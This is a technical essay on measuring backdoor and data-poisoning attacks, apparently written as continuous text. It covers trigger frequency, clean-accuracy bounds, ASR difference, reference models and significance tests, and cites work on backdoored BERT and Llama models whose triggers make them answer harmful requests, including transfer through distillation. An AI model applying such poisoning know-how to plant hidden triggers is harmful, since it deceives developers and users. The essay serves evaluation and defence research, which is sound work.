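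The number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share of the training set. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which studies models that describe computer code in words, found that 20 poisoned examples in a training set of 454,000 could introduce a backdoor. That is a poisoning rate of only 0.004%, and the paper recommends reporting both the number and the rate. For an ordinary trigger, an evaluation should also report how many clean training examples contain the trigger and how many of those have the target label.

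### Experiments that vary the trigger's frequency

In most published comparisons, rarer triggers work better, but how much better depends heavily on the amount of poisoned data. Chen and colleagues tested single-word triggers of varying frequency on three review datasets. The attack success rate was close to 100% in most settings and slightly higher for rarer words.

This is probably weak evidence that frequency hardly matters, because the paper's default setting adds a poisoned copy of every training example, so half the data is poisoned. If the frequency test used this default, as seems likely, even a word in 40% of clean reviews, split evenly between two labels, would have the target label in 86% of its appearances, and the clean examples would have had little chance of affecting the result.

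The effect was clearer when the trigger was a verb tense. With the future perfect continuous ("will have been losing"), which reviewers hardly ever use, the ASR was nearly 100% on both IMDb and SST-5. The present perfect ("has lost") appears in 44% of the IMDb reviews and 5.3% of the SST-5 sentences. When it was the trigger instead, both ASR and clean accuracy fell by about 10% on IMDb, while the ASR fell by only 0.5% on SST-5.

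The comparison between the two datasets is confounded because the IMDb model was an older and much smaller type of network than the BERT model used for SST-5. Their test with the passive voice as trigger suggests that the difference in models matters. By their count, the passive appears in 3.0% of IMDb, less often than the present perfect appears in SST-5, yet the attack lowered clean accuracy by 4.5% and reached an ASR of 94.1%. So prevalence can't be the whole explanation. The comparison between two tenses on IMDb is better evidence because it uses the same data and model for both.

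*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) held the poisoning rate at 5% on IMDb and changed only the trigger word, using "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous", listed here from most to least frequent. The attack success rate rose notably from "strong" to "vigorous", and clean accuracy fell only slightly with each word. This fits the counting argument, but four words are a small sample, and they differ in more than frequency. Reviewers probably use "powerful" as praise more often than "capable", which breaks the assumption that the trigger carries no information about the label.

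An experiment on trigger frequency needs a poisoning rate at which the attack sometimes fails, because no difference is visible if every trigger scores 100%. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* used a rate of 0.1% for this reason. It put different words into the same short piece of trigger code and retrained the model for each one, so that little else changed. It also measured the false trigger rate (FTR), which is how often the target output appears when the full trigger is absent. A word's frequency had a statistically significant correlation with FTR in only one model, CodeT5. In the others, the average FTR was below 0.01%, which left almost no variation to explain. Every word tested was rarer than the code around it, whose rarest word appears in 1% of examples, so the experiment compares rare triggers with even rarer ones and doesn't show how a common trigger behaves.

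### When clean training comes after the backdoor

When a victim downloads a backdoored model and trains it further, new examples that contain the trigger without the attacker's label can weaken the backdoor. Language models represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. Kurita and colleagues explain that further training barely changes the embedding of a token that hardly ever appears in the new data. A rare trigger therefore keeps the meaning the attacker gave it, but training updates the embedding of a common trigger each time it appears.

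In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested how a trigger's rarity affects ASR, using a backdoored BERT model and three sets of clean training data. They sorted possible triggers into four levels of rarity and drew six tokens at random from each. The lowest level held tokens that appear in the victim's data, the next held tokens whose embeddings are close to those, and the two highest held tokens whose embeddings are further away. Triggers that appeared in the victim's data had a much lower average ASR than the rest, under 20% on the Enron e-mails.

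Average ASR continued to rise, and varied less, as the tokens became less similar to those in the victim's data. A trigger that is absent from clean data can still lose strength because the clean data contains similar tokens, which a word count would miss. The levels don't measure frequency, though, since the lowest level includes both tokens that appear once in the e-mails and tokens that appear in every e-mail. Rarity and separability therefore need separate checks.

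### When common words help the backdoor spread

Frequency can also help the attacker. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a backdoor in a large "teacher" model passes to a small "student" model through knowledge distillation when the prompts are clean. In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

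They began with six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2, all meant to answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 model of the same size, using the popular Alpaca instruction dataset. A judge model then scored the answers to 300 harmful requests with the trigger (ASR) and without it (FTR). An untouched model had an FTR of about 1%. The last row of the table comes from a later experiment with their own attack on the same pair of models.

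| Trigger | Teacher FTR (%) | Teacher ASR (%) | Student FTR (%) | Student ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 2.7 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 5.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All three of those together | 5.3 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 3.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| "SUDO" | 12.7 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
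| Three common words together | 3.1 | 96.3 | 5.1 | 25.3 |

None of the six existing backdoors passed convincingly from teacher to student. The largest gap between a student's ASR and its FTR was 3 points, or nine requests out of 300. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the triggers, whose tokens appear in only about 1% of Alpaca instructions. Most of these teachers had weak backdoors, which could also explain the failure. But the "SUDO" teacher had an ASR of 93.3% and its student only 2.0%, so a strong backdoor in the teacher was not enough for transfer.

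Their own attack uses a trigger of several words that are each common but rarely occur together. For Alpaca, the words were "following", "given" and "sentence". Each appears in 3,792 to 5,425 instructions, but all three appear together in only 128. In their main experiment, with Llama 3 models, the student had an ASR of 23.9% for harmful requests. When the target output was a reply in French, it was 62.8%. FTR was 1.9% in both cases.

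De Muri and colleagues also kept the trigger fixed and changed how often its words appeared. They first removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the three words, then put these instructions back in stages and trained a new student each time. The more they put back, the more strongly the backdoor passed to the student. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, which were by far the most numerous. This is better evidence than a comparison between different words, though later students also had more training data overall.

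They also compared several ways of choosing the trigger words, from the most frequent in the dataset to words that never appear in it. Triggers made of frequent words generally transferred better to student models, most clearly when the target was French, but no method was best for every dataset. Single-word triggers transferred poorly, so frequency alone isn't enough to make a backdoor transfer.

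These results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that triggers work less well when they appear in the later training data, but the labels come from different sources. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the victim trains on correct labels, so each clean example that contains the trigger weakens the backdoor. In distillation, the backdoored teacher supplies the labels. A single trigger word seldom changes the teacher's visible reply, but it makes the target output slightly more probable, and the student learns to match those probabilities. An evaluator should therefore check where the labels came from for examples that contain the trigger, as well as how many such examples there are.

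The count also depends on which dataset the evaluator uses. De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction containing a trigger word from the clean part of the teacher's training data. So although "given" is one of the most common words in Alpaca, it appeared only in the teacher's poisoned examples, just like "cf". Counting it in general English or in the student's data would have wrongly suggested that the teacher was trained on thousands of clean examples containing the word.

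In two of their other students, much of the ASR did not depend on the trigger. A Qwen student had an ASR of 63.3%, but it also answered 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher had an ASR of 20.7% and an FTR of 21.1%. Distillation had made the Mistral student more likely to answer harmful requests, whether or not they contained the trigger.

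## Reading clean accuracy when clean inputs contain the trigger

When the trigger is an ordinary feature, some clean test inputs contain it, so clean accuracy (CA) partly measures the backdoor itself. Suppose the trigger is "film" and the target label is "positive". A clean negative review that contains "film" counts towards CA, but a working backdoor makes the model label it positive. How much CA falls depends on how many clean inputs contain the trigger, what their true labels are, and how well the reference model classified them.

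### An upper limit on the loss

In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive a limit for an idealised backdoor. They study models that predict properties of molecules, such as whether a drug can enter the brain. Their trigger is a small group of atoms attached to a molecule, and some ordinary molecules may already contain that group.

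Let $z(x)=1$ if a clean input $x$ contains the trigger and $z(x)=0$ if it doesn't. Let $f_0$ be a model without a backdoor. The idealised backdoored model $f_b$ outputs the target label $y_t$ whenever $z(x)=1$, and otherwise gives the same answer as $f_0$. Then

$$\Pr[f_b(x)\neq y]\;\leq\;\Pr[f_0(x)\neq y]+\Pr[z(x)=1,\;y\neq y_t].$$

The proof treats each input separately. If the input lacks the trigger, the two models agree, so the backdoor adds no error. If it contains the trigger and its true label is the target, $f_b$ is right. If it contains the trigger and has another label, $f_b$ is wrong, which adds at most one error, and none if $f_0$ is also wrong. Averaging over all clean inputs gives the bound.

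CA can therefore fall by no more than the share of clean inputs that contain the trigger and have a label other than the target. If the trigger is a word that appears in 1% of reviews, and half of those reviews are positive, the limit is 0.5 percentage points. The limit also holds if the backdoor fires on only some of these inputs, as long as the model agrees with $f_0$ everywhere else.

Real poisoning can break that last condition, because training adjusts weights that the model uses for every input. A drop larger than the limit suggests that this has happened. The passive-voice trigger in *BadNL* appears in 3.0% of IMDb reviews. If the backdoor affected only those reviews, it could lower CA by at most 3 points, or about 1.5 if half of them were positive, but CA fell by 4.5%. Either the model confused other grammar with the passive, the large amount of poison did more general harm, or the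 count missed some passives.

The same check applies to Nguyen and colleagues' own results. On BBBP, a set of about 2,000 molecules, their attack lowered CA from 86.34% to 81.08%. For the backdoor alone to cause this drop, at least 5.26% of the test molecules would have to contain the trigger and have a non-target label. That share is high for a method that can pick rare groups of atoms to avoid such overlap, so some of the loss probably came from molecules without the trigger.

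A rare trigger keeps the limit low, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that rarity doesn't guarantee stealth. They compared two versions of their attack on BBBP, both with a CA of about 81% and an ASR of about 69%. CA didn't show how differently the two would fare against a defence that removes unusual training examples. With the defence, ASR was still 68.74% for the version designed to make poisoned molecules resemble the target class, but fell to 31.48% for the version without that step.

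### The exact change

The bound ignores the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model already misclassified a negative review containing "film", the backdoor costs nothing there. If it misclassified a positive one, the backdoor corrects the mistake. For the idealised backdoor, the exact loss is

$$\text{CA}_0-\text{CA}_b=\Pr[z=1,\,y\neq y_t,\,f_0=y]-\Pr[z=1,\,y=y_t,\,f_0\neq y].$$

This is the accuracy lost on non-target inputs that the reference model got right, minus the accuracy gained on target-label inputs that it got wrong.

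There is a shorter form that is easier to use. Let $p$ be the trigger prevalence (the share of clean inputs that contain the trigger), $s$ the share of those inputs that have the target label, and $A_0$ the reference model's accuracy on them. A perfect backdoor gives them all the target label, so its accuracy on them is exactly $s$. Hence

$$\text{CA}_0-\text{CA}_b=p\,(A_0-s).$$

If $s$ is greater than $A_0$, the backdoor raises CA. Suppose a test set of 10,000 reviews has 500 that contain "superb", 480 of them positive and 20 negative. The reference model correctly labels 440 of the positive ones and 12 of the negative ones, which is 90.4% of the 500. A perfect backdoor with "positive" as its target gets 96% of them right. Overall CA rises by 0.28 points, even though the model now mislabels every negative review that contains "superb". A developer who only looks for a drop in accuracy would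 miss the backdoor.

Small rises do occur in practice. In Nguyen and colleagues' results for BACE, another set of molecules, CA was 71.64% without an attack and 72.64% under one of the older attacks they tested. The BACE test set has only about 150 molecules, so this one-point rise is a difference of one or two molecules, too few to attribute to the effect just described. Poisoned training could also have shifted a few predictions for unrelated reasons.

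### A word in 40% of reviews and a word in 1%

Suppose the trigger appears in 40% of reviews, half of them positive. If the reference model makes no mistakes, a perfect backdoor lowers CA by 20 points. If the reference model is 92% accurate on the reviews with the trigger, the loss is 0.40 × (0.92 − 0.50), or 16.8 points. Any developer who tests the model will notice a drop this large, so CA is enough to detect the attack in this case.

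So a high ASR and an unchanged CA can't both come from a backdoor that fires reliably on such a common word. If CA fell by only one point in this example, and the model was otherwise undamaged, the backdoor would be firing on roughly 6% of the reviews that already contain the word (1 ÷ 16.8). A high ASR would then show that the backdoor fires on inserted words, but would be little evidence that it fires on natural ones. *BadNL* reports a milder case, in which the trigger is the present perfect, found in 44% of IMDb reviews. A perfect backdoor could lower CA by up to 22 points if those reviews were evenly split, but CA fell by only about 10%.

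Now suppose the word appears in 1% of reviews, again evenly split, and a perfect backdoor cuts accuracy on those reviews from 92% to 50%. CA falls by 0.01 × 0.42, or 0.42 points. Even with 10,000 test reviews, the 95% margin on an accuracy of 92% is about 0.5 points. Testing both models on the same reviews removes some of that uncertainty, but not the variation between training runs. A gap of this size is therefore weak evidence of any effect. Dai and Chen's two backdoored models happened to differ by the same 0.42 points, and the one with less poison had the lower CA.

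### Accuracy with and without the trigger

The remedy is to split the clean test set by true label and by whether each input contains the trigger, then report the accuracy of the poisoned and reference models on each part. The table shows this breakdown for the 1% word, with "positive" as the target label and 10,000 test reviews.

| Clean test reviews | Number | Reference model correct | Poisoned model correct |
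|---|---|---|---|
| With the word, positive | 50 | 46 (92%) | 50 (100%) |
| With the word, negative | 50 | 46 (92%) | 0 (0%) |
| Without the word, positive | 4,950 | 4,554 (92%) | 4,554 (92%) |
| Without the word, negative | 4,950 | 4,554 (92%) | 4,554 (92%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 (92.00%) | 9,158 (91.58%) |

The overall row looks harmless, but the second row shows a complete failure on negative reviews that contain the word.

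Splitting by true label matters because 50% accuracy on the 100 reviews with the word isn't enough to show a backdoor. A model that guessed at random because the word confused it would also get about 50 right, but with about 25 in each of the first two rows, whereas a backdoor raises accuracy in one row and lowers it in the other. The split also reveals the "superb" case, where accuracy on reviews with the trigger rises overall but falls from 60% to zero on the negative ones.

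The reference model is needed because inputs with the trigger may be unusually hard or easy for any model. Reviews that contain "but" often mix praise and complaint. If the poisoned model gets 80% of them right and 92% of the others, and the reference model gets 81% and 92%, little of the poisoned model's 12-point gap is due to the poisoning.

The groups can be very small. A test set of 1,000 reviews would have only about five negative reviews containing the 1% word. Even if the poisoned model got all five wrong, its true accuracy on such reviews could be as high as 45%, by the earlier calculation for zero successes. An evaluator with so few examples should collect more clean reviews that contain the word and report the count beside every percentage. These extra reviews can be used to measure accuracy within each group, but adding them to the main test set would make the trigger more common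 there and distort CA.

### Clean-image backdoors

In a clean-image backdoor attack, the attacker can change the training labels but not the images. This could happen if a company collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. The trigger must then be a feature that benign images already contain, so the problem with CA is inherent to the attack.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who relabels every training photograph taken on a cloudy day. Ideally, the share of images with the chosen feature equals the poisoning rate. If the share is larger, some images with the feature keep their correct labels and weaken the backdoor. If it is very small, the model may memorise those images without learning the feature.

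Test images normally come from the same population as training images, so the feature should be about as common among them. If the attacker relabels 5% of the images, all from other classes, then roughly 5% of test images will have the feature and a non-target label, and a perfect backdoor could lower CA by up to about 5 points. Unlike an attacker who uses "cf" as the trigger, a clean-image attacker can't add more poison without the trigger also being more common in clean test data.

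Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off between attack success rate and clean accuracy in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. Averaged over six image datasets, earlier methods often lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy to reach an attack success rate above 50%. The researchers attribute the loss to features that the relabelled images share with benign test images, which lead the model to misclassify those test images. They add that the drop need not equal the poisoning rate, because it depends on the rule the model learns.

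Their own method looks for a feature that is easy to recognise but has little to do with an image's class, usually something about the image's colours. On CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR above 90% and lowered CA by less than 0.5 points.

Despite the title, this result fits the bound. By default, the attack poisons 1% of the images outside the target class, which is 0.9% of CIFAR-10. If the feature is equally common in the test set, a backdoor that affects only images with the feature can't lower clean accuracy by more than 0.9 points. The advance is getting a high ASR from so few images. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the feature is weak in the relabelled training images but strong in the edited test images. The trade-off also returns on harder data. When they cut the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1%, ASR stayed at 98.5% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 96.7% to 45.9% on CIFAR-100,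 which has a hundred classes.

They also found that an attack can harm one class far more than the average shows. An earlier method called FLIP, set to make a model label one CIFAR-10 class as another, lowered CA by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points for the class under attack. Since each class is a tenth of the test set, that class accounts for 1.33 of the 1.7 points, and the other nine lost about 0.4 points each. Another method, CIB, attacks models that list all the objects in a photograph. On one dataset, it lowered average precision, a score for such lists, by about 2 points overall and about 20 for the source class.

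Measuring accuracy by class would reveal both of these attacks without any knowledge of the trigger. This works less well if the trigger is spread evenly over many classes, because then no single class loses much accuracy. Finding the damage in that case requires splitting the test set into inputs with and without the trigger.

### Target damage and collateral damage

Research on subpopulation poisoning already has names for the two halves of this split. In these attacks, the attacker wants the model to fail on one kind of natural input and work normally on everything else, and doesn't modify anything at test time. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define the group with a filter $F(x)$, which equals 1 for its members and 0 for all other inputs. Writing $f_p$ for the poisoned model, they measure

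$$\text{target damage}=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1]-\Pr[f_0(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1],$$

$$\text{collateral damage}=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0]-\Pr[f_0(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0].$$

Target damage is the rise in error inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. The filter can be any yes-or-no test, including whether a text contains a certain word. With the trigger as the filter,

$$\text{CA}_0-\text{CA}_p=p\times\text{target damage}+(1-p)\times\text{collateral damage}.$$

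Unlike the earlier formula, this one holds regardless of how well the backdoor works or whether it also affects inputs without the trigger.

When the trigger is rare, collateral damage counts for far more in the sum. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues divided IMDb reviews into 100 groups by how a model represents them, then poisoned a BERT classifier's training data with mislabelled reviews from one group at a time. With two poisoned reviews for each member of the group, target damage was 50.6 points in the worst-hit group and averaged 30.3 points over the worst five. They tried only a sample of the groups and report the worst results, so a typical group would have less target damage.

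Collateral damage in that experiment never exceeded 0.99 points. But an average group contains only 1% of the reviews, so target damage of 50.6 points lowers CA by about 0.5 points, while collateral damage of 0.99 points would lower it by about 1 point. At those values, most of the drop in CA would come from collateral damage. Collateral damage can also be negative. When they retrained only the last part of BERT, with half as much poison, it averaged −0.29 points, enough to cancel the effect on CA of much larger target damage in a group of this size.

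Target damage counts every kind of error and averages over all labels, so for the 1% word it would be 42 points, even though the model fails on every negative review. Jagielski and colleagues note that the definition can be adapted to a particular target class, and an evaluator should do this by reporting non-target inputs separately. When discussing backdoors, they instead apply target damage to inputs with an added trigger and collateral damage to all natural inputs. That division works for "cf", but for an ordinary trigger it counts accidental activations as collateral damage, together with errors on inputs that don't contain the trigger.

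Trigger prevalence can't replace these measurements, because groups of similar size can differ greatly in how easily poison affects them. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that an attack's effectiveness closely follows the gap in training loss between the clean model and a model that gets the group wrong. Two words that each appear in 1% of reviews have the same maximum CA loss if their labels are split in the same way, but an attack using one may do serious damage while an attack using the other does almost none.

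## Subtracting what an unpoisoned model already does

An attack success rate (ASR) counts every triggered input that gets the target output, including those that would have got it from an unpoisoned model. This hardly matters for a string like "cf", for which Kurita and colleagues' unpoisoned model had an ASR of 4.2%. An unpoisoned model's ASR can be far higher with an ordinary trigger, and it was 79.45% for one trigger in the 2022 paper that introduced the ASR difference (ASRD). To see what the poison added, an evaluator needs the reference ASR, the rate at which a reference model gives the target output on the same triggered inputs.

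### Why an unpoisoned model gives the target output

Some words, such as "superb" in a film review, push even an unpoisoned model towards the target label. Adding the trigger can also change the true label, especially when the trigger is a writing style or a grammatical form, because a program then has to rewrite the whole input. The ASRD paper lists several rewritten film reviews whose true label had changed to the attacker's target. A model would be correct to label one of them, "this is the great work of polanski", as positive.

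A rewritten input may keep its true label but look unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews, for example, will make more mistakes on reviews in mock-biblical prose. In a two-class task, every mistake on a non-target input gives the target label, so it counts as attack success even when no backdoor caused it. With ten classes, a mistake can give any of nine labels, only one of which is the target.

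Finally, the model may confuse the two classes even if the trigger has no effect on it. *WeDef* (2022), which proposes a defence for text classifiers, works this out for two classes. If an unpoisoned model ignores the trigger, it gives each input the same label with and without it, so

$$\text{ASR}_0 = 1-\text{accuracy}.$$

A model with 91% accuracy would therefore have a reference ASR of about 9% for a meaningless string. Strictly, the formula uses accuracy on non-target inputs, which can differ from overall accuracy. Kurita and colleagues' unpoisoned model was 92.9% accurate overall, which would suggest a reference ASR of 7.1%, but they measured 4.2%.

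### The attack success rate difference

The ASRD paper argues that a backdoor's strength lies in the trigger's effect, so mistakes that the backdoor didn't cause shouldn't count towards it. Writing $\text{ASR}_p$ for the poisoned model's rate and $\text{ASR}_0$ for the reference ASR, the proposed metric is

$$\text{ASRD}=\left|\text{ASR}_p-\text{ASR}_0\right|.$$

The table gives results for BERT classifiers on SST-2. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its figures.

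| Trigger | Reference ASR (%) | Poisoned ASR (%) | ASRD (points) | Most it could gain (points) | Share of that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 | 20.55 | 68% |
| Sentence structure | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 | 74.54 | 98% |
| Inserted rare word | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 | 91.08 | 100% |

The three attacks have similar ASRs, but ASR alone overstates the strength of the poetry attack because a model with no backdoor already assigns the target label to almost four in five reviews rewritten as poetry. The rare word's reference ASR is close to what *WeDef*'s formula predicts for a classifier with about 91% accuracy.

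The paper traces the high reference ASRs to unusual inputs and mislabelled ones. It looks for the mislabelled ones using a score called the area under the margin, which measures how much higher a model rates an example's given label than the alternatives during training. A low score suggests that the label is wrong. The paper calls these examples only "possibly" mislabelled because the score is sometimes wrong. A correctly labelled but unusual example can also be hard to learn, so the score alone can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

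When a model gets an unusual review wrong, that is a real error, and an attacker could exploit it. But if a review's true label has changed to the target label, a model that gives that label is correct, and the review should be left out of both ASRs. Suppose the reference model gives the target label to 79 of 100 triggered reviews and the poisoned model to 93, but 40 of the reviews now really have that label and both models get them right. Without those 40, the rates are 39/60 (65%) and 53/60 (88%), and the ASRD rises from 14 points to 23. Subtracting the reference ASR therefore doesn't replace checking labels. *BITE* (Yan et al.) separately measures "label consistency", which is whether the poisoning preserves the original label.

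The paper concludes that earlier work overestimated attacks that use a style or a sentence structure as the trigger. Its evidence is much stronger for style. With BERT, a Bible-style trigger had an ASRD of 14.72 points on SST-2, and on posts from a hate-speech forum the style attack's ASRD was about one point, too low to count as a backdoor attack by the paper's standard. The sentence-structure trigger had an ASRD of 88.07 points on news articles and 95.43 on offensive posts, so most of its ASR remains after the subtraction.

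*Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison for image models and calls the reference ASR "ASR-B", for baseline. In its experiments, an existing attack's ASR on one kind of image model was only 2.83 points above this baseline on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 13.78 points above it on STL10.

### Choosing the reference

The reference model should differ from the poisoned one only in the poison. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) show how much the choice of reference model matters in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) FLAN-T5, a small language model, to classify film reviews from SST-2. For the poisoned version, they added one word to the end of 5% of the positive training reviews. They then added the same word to negative test reviews and measured how often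 each model classified them as positive.

| Trigger word | Before fine-tuning (%) | Fine-tuned without poison (%) | Fine-tuned with poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seriously" | 14.04 | 6.58 | 93.86 |
| "Honestly" | 9.32 | 8.22 | 71.38 |
| "Xylophone" | 17.21 | 8.88 | 84.76 |

The middle column is the right reference. It gives an ASRD of 87.28 points for "Seriously", whereas the model before fine-tuning would give 79.82, which mixes the effect of the poison with the benefit of ordinary training. The two common words have slightly lower reference ASRs than "Xylophone", so an ordinary trigger doesn't always have a high reference ASR. These words carry little sentiment, and adding one after the review doesn't change the review's own text.

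The reference ASR must also be measured on new inputs. On the reviews used for fine-tuning, the unpoisoned model's ASR was 0.12% to 0.18% for all three words, because it had learned their correct labels. Subtracting that from an ASR measured on test reviews would remove almost nothing.

The reference ASR changes with the test set, even with the same model and trigger, so each test set needs its own reference figure. Another of Raghuram and colleagues' experiments used the trigger "Give your honest opinion." and models trained on IMDb and Yelp reviews. The poisoned model had an ASR of 100% on all four test sets, but the reference ASR was 4.54% on Yelp and 16.45% on SST-2.

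The reference ASR also varies with the classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study a CIFAR-10 attack that alters only training labels. They measure ASR on images of one class, such as dogs, that the attacker wants the model to assign to another, such as cats. They also train a model on the correct labels and call its ASR for each pair the "clean-label floor", a name unrelated to clean-label attacks. The floor is 0.001 for trucks classified as deer (1 image in 1,000) and 0.061 for dogs classified as cats (61 in 1,000).

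Comparing the defended model's ASR with zero instead of this floor understates how well their defence worked. Deleting suspicious training examples reduced the ASR for dogs and cats from 94.67% to 24.30%. About 6 points of the remainder are mistakes that an unpoisoned model also makes, which leaves roughly 18 points for the backdoor. For trucks and deer, the defended model's ASR of 0.2% is almost the same as the floor of 0.1%.

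### The ceiling

ASRD can't exceed 100 minus the reference ASR. The poetry trigger could gain at most 20.55 points, so its ASRD would look weak even if the backdoor worked on every input. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the room available:

$$G=\frac{\text{ASR}_p-\text{ASR}_0}{1-\text{ASR}_0}.$$

For the poetry trigger, $G$ is 13.90/20.55, or about 68%. The sentence-structure trigger is about five times as strong as the poetry trigger by ASRD, but only about 1.4 times as strong by $G$.

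ASRD measures how many more triggered inputs get the target output because of the poison, which for poetry is about 14 in every 100. An attacker would care about this when deciding whether poisoning is worth the trouble. $G$ is closer to the chance that the backdoor works on an input that the trigger alone wouldn't have changed, assuming the poison never turns a success into a failure. $G$ is unstable when the reference ASR is very high. With a reference ASR of 95%, one extra point in the poisoned model's ASR raises $G$ by 20 points. Publishing both ASRs lets readers calculate ASRD and $G$.

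A trigger with a low ASRD can still be harmful. The ASRD paper proposes a defence that cut the poetry trigger's ASRD from 13.90 points to 1.89. If the reference ASR stayed at 79.45%, then between 77.56% and 81.34% of the rewritten reviews still got the target label. The defence had removed most of the poison's contribution, but an attacker could still get the wrong label about four times in five just by rewriting the review.

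### The absolute value and variation between runs

Taking the absolute value hides whether the poison raised or lowered the rate, which can reverse a ranking. Results in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) show this. One task is to decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and the target label is "no flaw". One trigger replaces a number with an equivalent expression. The unpoisoned model's ASR for this trigger was 58.13%.

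With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, Lee and colleagues' own attack had an ASR of 61.33%, which is 3.20 points above the reference. An attack that poisoned randomly chosen examples had an ASR of 53.80%, which is 4.33 points below it. ASRD ignores the sign of the difference, so it would rate the random attack as stronger, even though that attack's model gave the target label less often than an unpoisoned one. Evaluations should keep the sign, as Lee and colleagues do by reporting how far each ASR exceeds the reference.

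Taking the absolute value also makes noise look like attack strength. Suppose the poison does nothing, and each model's ASR is normally distributed across runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average signed difference between a poisoned and a reference run is zero, but the average absolute difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 5 points and the evaluator calculates ASRD separately for each pair of runs, an attack with no effect would have an average ASRD of 5.6 points.

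The reference needs repeated runs as much as the poisoned model does. In Lee and colleagues' flaw-detection task, the reference ASR ranged from 50.78% to 63.43% across five triggers, and its standard deviation ranged from 0.14 to 5.95 points. For the most variable trigger, which renames a function, a single reference run could easily be 6 points too high or too low, making the ASRD wrong by the same amount.

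Lee and colleagues mark a result as showing no clear evidence of a backdoor, and leave it out of their ranking, if the attack's average ASR is no higher than the reference ASR plus one standard deviation of the reference. This rule excludes results that might otherwise look like moderate successes, including several ASRs between 53% and 59%.

It is still a lenient test, because it ignores variation in the poisoned runs. For a trigger that inserts a statement with no effect, the reference ASR was 56.71% with a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, so any average above 56.85% passed. Random poisoning at 0.1% averaged 60.59% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.97. A better test compares the gain with its standard error:

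$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_p^2}{n_p}+\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}},$$

where $s_p$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of the poisoned and reference runs and $n_p$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of runs. Here the gain is 3.88 points and the standard error about 3.1, which is weak evidence of any backdoor. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues also say that random poisoning installs almost none at this rate, a stricter judgement than their rule gives.

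An average gain can also be far from the gain in any individual run. On a second task, detecting whether two pieces of code do the same thing, one attack using random poisoning had an average ASR of 54.49%, with a standard deviation of 45.17 points, against a reference of 8.08%. Some runs were almost certainly near 100% and others near the reference, so the average gain of 46 points combines models with a strong backdoor and models with none.

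Some targets don't need a reference. On a third task, Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote the attacker's code exactly. An unpoisoned model would almost never do this, so the ASR already measures the gain from poisoning. The same is true of the terminal commands in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which unpoisoned models never produced.

### Counting the inputs that change

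Two averages can't show which inputs the poison affected. Suppose an evaluator runs both models on the same $N$ triggered inputs. Let $b$ be the number that get the target output only from the poisoned model, and $c$ the number that get it only from the reference model. Inputs on which the models agree cancel out, so

$$\text{ASR}_p-\text{ASR}_0=\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

For the poetry trigger, $b-c$ is 13.90% of the inputs, but $b$ could be anywhere from 13.90% to 20.55%, with $c$ between zero and 6.65%. The poison may therefore have converted between 68% and 100% of the inputs that the reference model hadn't given the target label. Counting $b$ and $c$ would give the exact share and requires no extra runs of either model.

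The counts also show how strong the evidence is. Suppose the reference model gives the target label to 50 of 500 triggered reviews and the poisoned model gives it to 60, an ASRD of 2 points. If the poisoned model gained 10 reviews and lost none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten changes that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way about once in 500 tries, counting both directions. If it gained 40 and lost 30, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 28% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

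The test treats the two trained models as fixed, so it can't show whether the poison or the random seed caused the changes. Two unpoisoned models trained with different seeds will also disagree on some inputs. An evaluator should count those disagreements too, and check whether predictions change towards the target more often between the reference and poisoned models than between two reference models.

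Running both models on each input, with and without the trigger, gives four outputs, and their pattern helps identify the cause. In the table, "yes" means the model gave the target label to a non-target input.

| Reference, no trigger | Reference, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | The backdoor |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The trigger's own meaning, or the rewriting |
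| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An input that both models find hard |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | A change caused by training that doesn't need the added trigger |

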